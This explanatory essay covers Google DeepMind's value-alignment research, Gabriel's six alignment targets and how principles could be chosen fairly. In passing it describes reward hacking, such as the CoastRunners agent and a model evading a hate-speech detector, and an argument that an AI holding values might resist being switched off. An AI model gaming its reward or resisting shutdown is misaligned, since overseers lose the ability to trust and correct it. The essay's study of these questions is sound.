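# Google DeepMind's ethics research on value alignment, and its links to AGI safety and Gemini

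## What is this research, and who does it?

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini AI models, employs philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers. Some of them study value alignment, or the questions of what values an AI system should act on, who should choose those values, and how to tell whether a system has them. Since 2020 they have published philosophical papers, a book-length report on AI assistants, and experiments in which members of the public choose principles for an AI system or use AI to look for common ground.

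Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to write a letter ordering a tenant out within a week. The law gives the tenant two months, and the landlord is counting on the tenant not to know this. An assistant that does what the landlord intends will write a firm, official-sounding letter with the false deadline. An assistant that does what is right will leave the false deadline out, and might offer to draft a lawful notice instead. The assistants can differ in this way even if both fully understand what the landlord wants.

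Intent alignment means making an AI system do what its user or developer intends. Value alignment means making it act on principles or values that are right or fair, and not only on what someone asks for. For most requests, such as a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, the distinction makes no difference, because the right thing to do is what the person wants. It matters in the landlord's case, even if the developer has told the assistant never to help deceive anyone. An assistant that refuses the landlord is then doing what the developer intends, but that doesn't explain why the developer chose that rule or whether it was a good one.

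Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at the company, wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), the paper on which much of the later work builds. It treats intentions as one of six possible targets for alignment. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between what people say and what they mean, but he doubts that they should stop there. People form intentions on bad information or poor reasoning, and some people intend harm. A system that works much faster than its user also cannot wait for a new instruction at every step, so it needs sound defaults for situations nobody foresaw. It may even need some grasp of values to follow an intention, for instance when someone tells it to "do what is best for everyone". Four years later, in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) described the resulting ideal as an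 assistant that is "loyal but not too loyal" to its users.

### The technical question and the normative question

Gabriel divides the alignment problem into two questions. The technical question is how to give an AI system any values at all, so that it reliably acts on them. This includes the problem of reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and the difficulty of checking the work of a system more capable than the people checking it. The normative question is which values the system should have.

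Gabriel distinguishes two answers to the normative question. On the minimalist conception, developers tie the system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes. On the maximalist conception, they align it with the correct or best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. He suspects that minimalism will not be enough, because a system can be safe and reliable but still far from what is best. The landlord's letter illustrates this, since the tenant loses a home even though the assistant does not malfunction and no catastrophe follows.

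The "simple thesis", as Gabriel calls it, is that engineers can settle the technical question first and load whatever values they like afterwards. Whether this is true depends on how engineers put values into a system. For a language model, they do this by training it on human judgements.

### Training from human feedback

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing, mostly from the internet, to assign a probability to each possible next word. Nothing in that stage makes it behave like an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues describe how developers then adapt it. The developers fine-tune the model, or train it further, on demonstrations, which are examples of good conversations. Next they ask people to judge the model's own outputs, commonly by choosing the better of two answers to the same request. They use many such comparisons to train a separate reward model,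 which gives any answer a score. Usually, they fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73 per cent. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

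A cheaper variant is to leave the language model unchanged and use the reward model only to filter out answers with low scores. In a newer variant, another AI model judges the answers against a written list of principles, which some developers call a constitution.

Each stage can go wrong technically. Gabriel and colleagues describe a hate speech detector that learns that words naming a social group usually signal hate speech. A language model trained against that detector can then score well by producing hate speech that avoids those words. Better engineering might fix this. Gabriel and colleagues also point out that the reward model reproduces the opinions of particular raters, which better engineering would not fix. Raters judge partly from their own backgrounds, and they disagree with one another. Developers often merge their answers into a single verdict, which drops minority views,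 and the finished model may then serve people quite unlike the raters. When developers write principles instead, they often choose them in private, drawing on company policy, legal texts and human rights documents. So someone has already answered the normative question by the time training ends, even if nobody discussed it.

Gabriel's case against the simple thesis has two parts, and one has held up better than the other. In 2020 he pointed out that reinforcement learning maximises a total, so it suits utilitarianism, the theory that the right action produces the greatest happiness overall. Rights fit less easily, because a larger total elsewhere cannot override them. Theories that require an agent to weigh reasons seemed harder still, since Gabriel thought most systems of the time were far from being able to do this. He concluded that the methods engineers use may influence which values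 they can encode. Language models have since weakened this part of the case. A developer can now state a right as a sentence, and a model can discuss reasons for and against an action in ordinary language, although neither ability guarantees that the model will respect the right under pressure.

Gabriel's other argument still holds. Some researchers hoped to avoid choosing principles by having systems learn values from human behaviour. Gabriel replied that someone would still have to choose which people the system learns from, whether to include those who behave badly, and, if it imitates a moral expert, who picks the expert. People don't always do what they ought to do, so no amount of data about their behaviour can settle these questions. For example, a model trained on real letters from landlords would learn to reproduce them, including any that landlords ought not to have sent.

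### The people and teams

The philosophical work comes mainly from the Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team (HEART). Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Humanity, Ethics and Alignment*, a job advertisement with a November 2024 deadline, places HEART within the company's "responsibility research" and lists its subjects as AI agents, advanced assistants and value alignment. The team's members come from philosophy, political science, science and technology studies, computer science and other fields. In *Matija Franklin*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, team member Matija Franklin describes his work as anticipating the effects of advanced AI on society and guiding the design of AI agents.

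Gabriel leads the team and joined the company in August 2017, according to an online profile, me.sh's *Iason Gabriel*. Before that he taught philosophy at Oxford and worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Lebanon and Sudan, according to MINT Lab's biography, *Iason Gabriel*. That biography lists him as part of the "Ethics Research Team", which is probably the same group under another name.

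HEART's largest publication, the 2024 assistants report, has 57 authors and drew on people far outside the team. In a 2025 Google Workspace interview, *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel*, Gabriel said the collaboration lasted almost two years. He and his co-leads, Arianna Manzini and Geoff Keeling, asked specialists in privacy, safety, economics and other subjects what their subjects would look like in a world with a million or a billion AI agents.

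Laura Weidinger, William Isaac and others at the company work on sociotechnical evaluation. They test an AI system together with the people who use it and the institutions around it, whereas ordinary tests examine only the model. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers, including Raphael Koster, Michiel Bakker, Michael Henry Tessler and Christopher Summerfield, ran the experiments on democratic choice and deliberation. Researchers also work across these groups, and Weidinger, Gabriel and Summerfield have run an experiment together.

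Writing the company's rules is a separate job. According to Google DeepMind's job advertisement *AI Ethics and Safety Policy Researcher*, researchers on the Responsible Development & Innovation team do this by turning work on risks such as persuasion and personalisation into guidelines and policies.

All of these people are separate from the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe their team as the company's main one working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. A later recruitment post, *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, refers to "severe harms" instead and traces the team to two earlier ones, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. The team's researchers look for ways to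 supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, study how models work internally, and test models for dangerous capabilities.

In October 2024 the safety team was part of a larger organisation led by Anca Dragan, which also included Gemini Safety and Voices of All in Alignment. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the then-current Gemini models. Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques for handling a plurality of values and viewpoints, a subject that might seem to belong to the ethicists. So people on the technical side of the company were also working on the normative question.

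The company's review bodies are divided in a similar way. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and projects against Google's AI Principles, while an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg deals with extreme risks from future systems. The two councils work closely together.

Most of these team descriptions date from 2024 and 2025, and some may be out of date. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people was leaving Google DeepMind.

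### The main works, 2020 to 2026

- 2020: Gabriel distinguished six alignment targets and asked how people who disagree could choose principles fairly.
- 2022: Koster and colleagues trained an AI system to design a way of sharing out money that players of an economic game would vote for.
- 2022: Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to write statements that people with differing opinions could accept.
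- 2022: Amelia Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow, a chatbot, to follow a written set of rules.
- 2023: Weidinger and colleagues tested which principles people choose for an AI assistant when they do not know their own position in the group.
- 2023: Weidinger and colleagues proposed a framework for sociotechnical evaluation.
- 2024: Stevie Bergman and colleagues asked members of underserved communities in the United States what rules a language model should follow.
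- 2024: Gabriel and colleagues described alignment as a relation among an AI system, its user, its developer and society.
- 2024: Tessler and colleagues presented the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that drafts statements a divided group can endorse.
- 2025: Gabriel and Keeling, in *A matter of principle?*, presented alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims.
- 2025: Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, proposed aligning institutions along with AI systems, with Gabriel and Tessler among many co-authors.
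- 2026: Julia Haas and colleagues set out how researchers could test the moral competence of language models.

The ethicists and the safety researchers know each other's work. Shah and colleagues list the assistants report among their collaborations and say that they contributed on value alignment, manipulation and persuasion. Allan Dafoe, one of the safety team's leaders in 2024, and Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on the team, both co-wrote the report. This shows that safety researchers helped with an ethics publication, but not that ethicists influenced safety work. A job advertisement describes ethicists contributing to "planning, development and evaluation practices", but this is a hope rather than evidence that they have done so.

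It therefore remains unclear without documentary evidence whether the ethics research leads AGI safety researchers to build or test anything differently, and whether it affects the rules, training or tests that determine how Gemini behaves.

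## What could an AI system be aligned with?

People who want AI to follow "human values" can mean different things. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 about giving a machine the purpose we "really desire". The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 refer to human values, and a 2018 research agenda by Jan Leike and colleagues refers to the user's intentions. Gabriel compared these statements in his 2020 paper and pointed out that desires, values and intentions can differ. He then described six possible alignment targets, mostly for one person using one AI system, ordered so that each fixes some fault in the one before.

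A single request, not one of Gabriel's examples, shows how all six differ. A user tells an AI assistant to move all their savings into a friend's investment scheme. The assistant can access the user's bank accounts and the scheme's accounts. The user doesn't know that the scheme pays early investors with later investors' deposits and will collapse when new deposits run out.

### Instructions and intentions

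An assistant aligned with instructions does what the user tells it to do. If told to empty the user's savings accounts, it empties even the one that holds next week's rent, and pays a penalty to break a fixed-term deposit. King Midas had the same problem when he got his wish and everything he touched turned to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to score points went round in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Gabriel worries that such failures could be far more serious. It is hard to write down everything a person cares about, so a system that follows a stated objective will probably maximise a stand-in for what the person wants. Even a stand-in that is almost right can lead to disaster when a powerful system maximises it.

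If the assistant follows expressed intentions instead, it does what the user means. It leaves the rent money where it is, asks about the penalty, and moves the rest. This is already hard for a machine, because the meaning of "all my savings" depends on how people pay rent and what they normally count as savings. Gabriel thought an AI system might need a complete model of human language and interaction to infer intentions from instructions.

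The user still loses almost everything, because the assistant has faithfully carried out an intention that rests on a false belief. Intentions are also incomplete. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, Gabriel described an intention as a partly filled-in plan that commits a person to some end. The user has no plan for what should happen if the scheme suspends withdrawals after half the money has been transferred, and the assistant may have to decide in seconds.

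### Preferences, revealed and informed

An assistant aligned with revealed preferences can fill such gaps by doing what the user's behaviour shows they prefer. Suppose ten years of bank records show that this user has only ever put money in insured accounts. The assistant infers a strong dislike of risk and holds the transfer back. For a user who bets heavily every weekend, it might send the money at once.

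This inference is difficult because many different preferences fit the same behaviour. Researchers who try to recover a person's goals from their actions, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, represent the goals as a reward function R, which gives each outcome a number. If some behaviour is the best way to maximise R, it is also the best way to maximise 2R, and a function that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour. Those ambiguities are harmless, but ambiguity matters in cases like the cautious bank records, which fit a user who fears losses, a user who has never heard of other investments, and a user who longs for excitement but is bad at arranging it. To choose between these explanations, the assistant has to make a controversial assumption about how rationally the user acts. Behaviour also gives little evidence of what people would want in emergencies, because they rarely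 face them.

Even if an AI system inferred people's preferences perfectly, acting on them could still be wrong. People harm themselves through ignorance, addiction or too little concern for their future. They also have preferences about how others live, and some of these are malicious. Preferences can adapt to hardship, too. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation. The user's caution could come from growing up poor and concluding that investment was for other people. An assistant that acted on this preference would then help keep them in the same financial position.

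These objections have persisted, partly because developers still train language models on people's choices between answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Gabriel among the earlier critics of basing alignment on preferences, and argues that the dominant practice has yet to take account of their arguments.

Informed preferences are the ones a person would have if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. An assistant with this target reads the scheme's accounts, concludes that a user looking for a safe return would not want the transfer, and explains why it has stopped. This avoids much of the harm, but the assistant can no longer infer preferences directly from the evidence. It has to correct what it observes, and someone must decide how it should do so.

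People who are well informed and reason well can also have bad aims. Gabriel takes this point from David Hume, who held that instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to one's ends, is compatible with any end. For example, a user who fully understood the scheme might want to put money in now and take it out before the collapse. Philosophers such as Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit reply that ends can also be irrational, as they would be for a person who gave up health and friends to count blades of grass. Gabriel does not try to refute them, but he notes that people who accept this richer idea of rationality disagree about which ends it requires, and he looks for a target that causes less dispute.

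### Well-being and values

Gabriel finds a possible target in the person's interests, or what is objectively good for them. Accounts of well-being differ, but most include health, security, shelter, education, relationships, self-worth and some control over one's own life. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel called well-being "a good proximate goal" for alignment. An assistant aligned with interests would refuse to stake everything the user owns, even if the user was well informed and wanted it to. It is less clear how firmly it should refuse, because control over one's life includes control over one's money, and Gabriel doesn't say how much weight that should get.

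But the early investors in this scheme do make a profit. If the assistant can predict roughly when the scheme will fail, investing a modest amount and withdrawing it in time benefits the user. Gabriel's central objection is that an act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. Stealing, for example, may benefit the thief. The same problem applies to the interests of a whole society, because punishing an innocent scapegoat might prevent a riot and would still be wrong.

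An assistant aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. On most moral views, it won't put any money into the scheme, because any gain would come from people who join later. It tells the user why. It may be more permissive than the well-being assistant if the user, knowing the facts, wants to give the friend their savings outright and nobody else is at risk. Many people would say that decision is the user's.

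Gabriel prefers values because moral principles can combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are nested in a similar way, since a robot must obey orders except where obeying would injure a human. A developer using such principles can respect the user's wishes and also set a fixed limit. Gabriel's preference does not depend on whether objective moral facts exist. In practice, developers would be aligning a system with people's beliefs about value in either case, and those beliefs have practical uses, such as helping communities to cooperate.

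Principles also help when people's claims conflict. A system could consider how badly off each person is, what choices they have made, and whether an action violates someone's rights, instead of maximizing total well-being. Principles can also cover what the other targets leave out or include only by chance. A system aligned with the preferences or interests of living people will protect future generations only as far as living people care about them, and Gabriel expects people to care less about generations further in the future. A principle can state that future people, animals, and the natural world all count.

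Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, added that values need not take the form of rules. Someone might want an AI system to be compassionate, which concerns how it would act in many different situations. It would make no sense to want this of a hammer, and with a car, one could ask only whether its designers had shown compassion.

The definition is weak where it refers to an "individual or society", because their moral beliefs can be as bad as their preferences. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Respondents tended to favour saving more lives over fewer, but in some countries they also gave more weight to people of high status. A car that followed those beliefs would be aligned with a society's values but still treat poor people unjustly. Gabriel responds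 by looking for fair procedures for choosing principles, which takes him from moral philosophy into politics.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that identifying a normative side of the problem does not provide a method for deciding which values should guide AI. This is fair to the distinction alone, but less fair to Gabriel's paper, a third of which is about such methods. LaCroix's own proposal is more useful. He locates misalignment along three axes: whether the system's objective matches the true goal, whether people can see and check what the system is doing, and whose goals count. The six targets deal mainly with the objective, and the last deals with whose goals count, but none covers whether people can check the system. The user in the savings case cannot easily tell whether the assistant has read the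 accounts correctly, and even an assistant with an excellent target could wreck a sound investment by mistake.

### A ladder or a list?

Gabriel's order, which ends with values, is only partly a series of improvements. Intentions are a better guide than literal instructions to what a person wants, and informed preferences are better still. Revealed preferences fit this progression less well. They give the assistant more evidence, but Gabriel said in the interview that they share many of the weaknesses of intentions, and they allow a person's past behaviour to override what the person says.

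The targets before well-being concern what people want. Well-being concerns what is good for a person, and values concern what people owe each other. A developer cannot assume that a later target is safer or better in every case, because moving to it can lose something. For example, the well-being assistant might block a generous gift that the intention-following assistant would have made, and many people would side with the intention-following assistant.

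Other writers classify the possible targets of alignment differently. Baum (2025) treats user intent, safety, morality and legality as separate aims. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* uses only two categories. Direct alignment is with the goals of whoever operates the system, and social alignment is with the goals of the wider society. This division is simpler, and it captures the most important step in the savings case, where the later investors' interests are first taken into account. But it is too coarse for the earlier steps, because "the operator's goals" could mean the user's words, habits or considered wishes, and the money ends up in different places depending on which is meant.

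Gabriel recommends aligning AI with principles that let people direct it within a widely endorsed moral framework, rather than with instructions, expressed intentions or revealed preferences alone. The earlier targets are still part of this approach. For most requests, the right principle will be to do what the user means.

### How much should developers aim for?

The six targets are different answers to what a system should follow. Gabriel's minimalist and maximalist conceptions differ in how much alignment should achieve. The minimalist conception requires only that AI avoid unsafe outcomes, while the maximalist one asks developers to try for the best scheme of values. A minimalist could accept an assistant that follows intentions, obeys a few firm limits and refuses to take part in fraud. Gabriel treats the rule that AI should not damage people's interests as a rough boundary of this kind,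 alongside safety.

His example of what minimalism misses is a system that recommends films and videos. A system built around people's immediate preferences offers stimulating, low-quality material that keeps them watching. One built around the people they would like to be might offer art-house films. One that served their interests might teach them to cook, and one built to improve their moral thinking might show them documentaries about factory farming. All four could be safe, so a developer who asks only about safety will choose between them without noticing, even though the choice affects how millions of people spend their evenings.

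The factory-farming version also shows why many people would resist maximalism, since viewers may not want a company to improve their morals. Gabriel takes this objection seriously. In the same interview, he said that the richer the vision of human flourishing, the more important it is that people endorse it collectively and can justify it from different points of view. His maximalism is broad in subject matter but less ambitious than its definition suggests, because later in the paper he rejects the idea of finding the true moral theory and building it into machines.

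### Can the values wait?

Someone who accepts all this might still want to load the values last, as the simple thesis allows. Gabriel does not claim to have refuted that thesis. He thinks openness to many values is a good design goal, but one that engineers would have to pursue deliberately.

His main evidence in 2020 was that reward maximisation suits consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their results, better than it suits rights. Suppose, for example, that a designer tries to protect a right by penalising violations, so that the system maximises R − λV, where R is the reward from everything else, V is the number of violations and λ is the penalty for each one. The system will violate the right whenever doing so raises R by more than λ, and a larger λ only raises that threshold. An infinite λ makes the right absolute, but if every available action carries some tiny risk of a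 violation, every action scores minus infinity and the system cannot choose between them.

Engineers can instead keep the limit separate and maximise R subject to a cap on V. Gabriel thought this was perhaps the most promising approach, but noted that designers must specify the constraints completely in advance and that trained systems respect them only approximately. He also mentioned "quantilizers", proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantilizer picks at random from a top tier of actions, say the best 5 per cent, instead of searching for the single best one. This would suit a moral view on which people need enough of something rather than as much as possible. Virtue ethics seemed harder to encode, because no formula captures what a wise or generous person would do in each situation.

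The leaning towards totals extends beyond reinforcement learning. *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) argues that a utilitarian approach dominates work on fairness in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. One reason may be that engineers need a number to optimise, and totals and averages are easy to compute.

Language models have weakened this evidence, because they learn from writing full of laws, promises, apologies and arguments about rights. Gabriel had written in a footnote that working with reasons would seem to need "an advanced grasp of natural language" and an ability to take another's perspective. Language models now have that grasp of language, and his later work reflects the change. In 2020 he gave contractualism, the theory that right principles are those people could agree to, as an example of a theory beyond most systems that existed then.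 *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, which he later wrote with Franklin, suggests that a version of contractualism might guide an AI system's moral thinking.

However, Constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of training against written principles, still applies those principles through reinforcement learning, as *Constitutional AI Alignment* describes. A principle such as "never help to deceive an investor" therefore reaches the trained model partly as a contribution to a score. If other parts of the score reward pleasing the user, they can outweigh the finite penalty for breaking the principle, and the model may learn to give way to a user who pushes hard enough.

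Written principles also don't settle every case. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that in a substantial share of the data people label for training, the principles either conflict or give no reason to favour one answer, so somebody has to judge. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this room for judgement "alignment discretion" and proposes ways to measure it in existing datasets. It compares labellers to judges and warns that labellers currently exercise far too much discretion without scrutiny. In the savings case, the principles "respect the user's choices" and "protect the user from harm" would both apply, and the model would learn whichever ranking the labellers preferred.

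So the simple thesis is more plausible than it was in 2020, but only in a narrow form. Developers can give nearly the same model quite different written principles, and it will behave differently. But they still answer some moral questions whenever they choose texts, labellers or the weight of a penalty, so they can't leave them all until later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Gabriel and Ghazavi also discuss, doesn't help the simple thesis either. According to Bostrom's thesis, any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. This implies that a system with the desired values could exist, but not that current methods can produce one.

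Some technical readers thought that Gabriel had the priorities wrong. In the comments on *Article review*, a 2020 forum post about his paper, one reader compared choosing values to buying a pizza cutter, which is a waste of money if the pizza never arrives. Another expected that most of the difficulty would be in specifying values at all, and thought it premature to worry about how to combine different people's values. A fair choice of principles will have been useless if the technical problem ends in catastrophe. But companies have since released assistants to the public, and each assistant already acts on somebody's answer to the normative question.

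### Is intent alignment the right first step?

Gabriel and Ghazavi conceded that alignment with instructions and intentions, or an ability to understand preferences, "may still be an important stepping stone" towards alignment with values. Many safety researchers would put it more strongly. Seth Herd, in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), argues that developers of the first AGI will probably aim for a system that does what its users mean and checks with them when in doubt. Its developers would not have to specify human values precisely before launch, and its users could correct it and get its help in keeping it aligned as it grows more capable. In the savings case, an assistant that only checks with the user ("this would include your rent money, and the accounts look odd to me") would prevent most of the harm to the user without any theory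 of well-being.

Herd has since become less confident that this will be easy. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he describes instruction-following as the main target in practice and likely to remain so, and he therefore wants researchers to find out how it could fail. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* defends a similar goal because it tolerates more error. A system pursuing its own vision of a good world has to get that vision right, whereas one that follows instructions safely mainly needs to reject certain actions, such as escaping human control, whatever they might achieve. This resembles the moral constraints that Gabriel thought would be hard to build into a reward-maximising agent, so an instruction-following system may need part of what he was asking for.

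In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Max Harms went further and proposed training AI to have no moral values at all, only to be corrigible, meaning that it defers to human control. He argued that adding values to an obedient system makes it less safe, because a system that aims to make the world good has a motive to resist being switched off by people it judges to be making the world worse.

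Millidge (2025), in *Do We Want Obedience or Alignment?*, considers obedience the greater danger, because perfectly obedient AI could give unaccountable power to whoever gives the orders, and human drives for status and competition are a poor guide to what is good for everyone. The savings assistant also illustrates this danger if the friend is the user, since an assistant that checks carefully with its user will help the friend find more investors. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?*, make a related case against alignment with intentions. They consider it incomplete because it gives too little guidance when several parties have a stake, and they think its usual justification is the wrong kind. They criticize the popular formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless" on the same grounds.

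In March 2026, MacAskill and Davidson's *The importance of AI character* described a growing public argument over whether AI should be "obedient" or "ethical", and traced it to the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. The two sides often have different fears. Herd and Harms fear what an AI system might do if its values were slightly wrong and nobody could correct it, while Millidge fears what its owners might do if it always obeyed. An assistant that follows its user within firm limits and never resists correction partly addresses both fears, and is close to what Gabriel recommended in 2020. However, it addresses Millidge's fear only if the owners cannot remove the limits at will. Owners' control also matters for the plan to start with obedience and add values later, because the people the obedient system serves would have to agree to the change.

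## Who should choose the principles when people disagree?

Developers will have to choose among conflicting values whether they give AI systems values now or later. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells an AI assistant that she has stopped believing in her family's religion, and asks for help hiding this from her parents. The assistant could help her, decline but keep her secret, or alert her parents through the family's shared account. Thoughtful people would disagree about which is right because they have different beliefs about faith, childhood and parental authority.

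The philosopher John Rawls expected such disagreements to last, and used the term "reasonable pluralism" for the fact that people who reason carefully and in good faith still hold conflicting beliefs about value. Gabriel starts from this fact. He thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory is the whole truth, since each of the main Western ones either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even a developer who found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree, and Gabriel warns that this could lead to domination. He therefore calls alignment a political problem rather than a metaphysical one. The task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair.

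A developer might prefer to handle the disagreement alone, by hedging between moral theories. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses a rule for this called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". The developer gives each theory i a probability pᵢ, works out how good each action a is under that theory, CWᵢ(a), and picks the action with the highest total Σ pᵢ · CWᵢ(a). Say the developer is 70 per cent confident in a theory on which alerting the girl's parents is worth −10, and 30 per cent confident in one on which it is worth +20, while keeping quiet is worth 0 on both. Alerting them scores 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 20 = −1, so the assistant keeps quiet. If the probabilities shift by ten percentage points, to 60 and 40 per cent, the score is +2 and the assistant alerts them. Gabriel objects to such methods because the developer still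 has to justify the result to people whose probabilities are different and just as reasonable.

Political philosophers have long asked how free and equal people who disagree can live under common rules. Gabriel borrows three of their procedures.

### Agreement on human rights

People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Some support human rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of preventing suffering. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

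A developer could look for such a consensus within each country and align AI systems with local principles of justice. Gabriel thinks this approach has limits. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and even decent societies conflict because their moral beliefs differ. AI may also resemble the internet, which has kept many of its original design principles wherever people use it. He therefore looks for principles with worldwide support and considers human rights the best candidate, since philosophers have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

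The most widely accepted rights give the least guidance. Almost everyone agrees that people have a right not to suffer violence, but this rules out few of the things an assistant might do and doesn't help it choose among the rest. Rights to food, health care or education would give designers a better idea of what to aim for, but fewer people accept them. Even people who accept the same text could disagree about what the assistant should do in the girl's case. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child protects a child's freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and the same article requires governments to respect parents' right to guide the child in using that freedom.

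Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals, so someone has to work out what those rights require of a machine. Gabriel considered whether the many published codes of AI ethics could fill the gap. A 2019 survey of 84 such documents found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but the codes differed on what these words meant. "Fairness", for instance, might mean only unbiased procedures, or it might also cover who gains and loses from the technology. Companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in them. Gabriel concluded that it might be premature to talk of a consensus.

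### The veil of ignorance

One can also ask what principles people would choose if nobody could favour themselves, rather than look for principles they already share. Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their position in society or even their own moral beliefs. In the girl's case, the choosers would not know whether they would be the daughter, a devout father or a parent who didn't mind. They might well choose to keep her secret unless she was in danger, because they could accept that rule in any of these positions.

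Gabriel guesses that people behind the veil would probably insist that AI be safe and rule out AI actions that benefit nobody. Somewhat more tentatively, he expects them to want opportunities for human control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. He thinks they might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of that last principle, an AI system would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

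But the choice depends on what kind of AI the principles are for. People would probably want a personal assistant to take their side, but not a system that allocates hospital beds. In 2020, Gabriel thought it too early to say which kinds of AI would matter, and he saw it as an advantage of the veil of ignorance that people behind it would choose different principles for different kinds. Companies now offer the same model for many purposes, so the people behind the veil would need to choose several sets of principles, and somebody outside it would have to decide which set applies.

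The result also depends on how people behind the veil treat risk. Suppose one rule gives three people well-being of 10, 10 and 1, and another gives them 6, 6 and 5. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being any of the three should pick the first rule, because its average is higher (7, against about 5.7). Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society should guard against the worst position, which favours the second. The veil removes selfish reasons for choosing a rule but doesn't settle this disagreement, so the case for egalitarian principles for AI depends partly on Rawls being right.

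In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger and colleagues tested the veil of ignorance in the laboratory. The paper gives a practical reason for using it to choose principles instead of judging case after case: the public can understand and debate a principle more easily than a large dataset of individual choices.

### Adding up people's views

Developers could also ask people what they think and combine the answers. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual judgements into collective ones, shows why this is harder than it sounds. One difficulty is that individuals are inconsistent. They may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change their answer when someone describes the same choice in different words. The other difficulty appears even when every individual is perfectly consistent. Suppose Ann, Bill and Cath rank the assistant's three options:

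| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Help the girl | Decline quietly | Alert her parents |
| Bill | Decline quietly | Alert her parents | Help the girl |
| Cath | Alert her parents | Help the girl | Decline quietly |

Cath ranks the options this way because she thinks the parents should know, but if they aren't going to, she would rather the girl had help than faced this alone.

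Ann and Cath prefer helping to declining, Ann and Bill prefer declining to alerting, and Bill and Cath prefer alerting to helping. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whatever the group chooses, two of the three would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They give power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the group votes first on helping against declining, helping wins and then loses to alerting. If it starts with declining against alerting, helping wins in the end, and if it starts with alerting against helping, declining wins.

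The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. When there are at least three options, no method of turning people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group ranking also puts X above Y.
- The group's order for X and Y depends only on how individuals order those two.
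- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

This problem has partial solutions. A majority cycle cannot arise if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Here the line runs from less to more involvement by the parents, and Cath does not fit the pattern because she prefers both ends to the middle. Discussion might change her ranking. Another solution is to ask people for scores instead of rankings, since total scores always give a consistent order. But somebody must decide whether Ann's 7 out of 10 means the same as Bill's, and voters have a reason to exaggerate.

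Gabriel thinks these results count most heavily against systems that would continuously combine everyone's moral preferences and act on the total. He is more hopeful about people discussing and voting on a few high-level principles, because their endorsement can give the principles a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't. This seems right, and countries hold elections despite Arrow's theorem. But the outcome of a vote partly depends on the voting method, so a developer who relies on a vote has to defend the method too.

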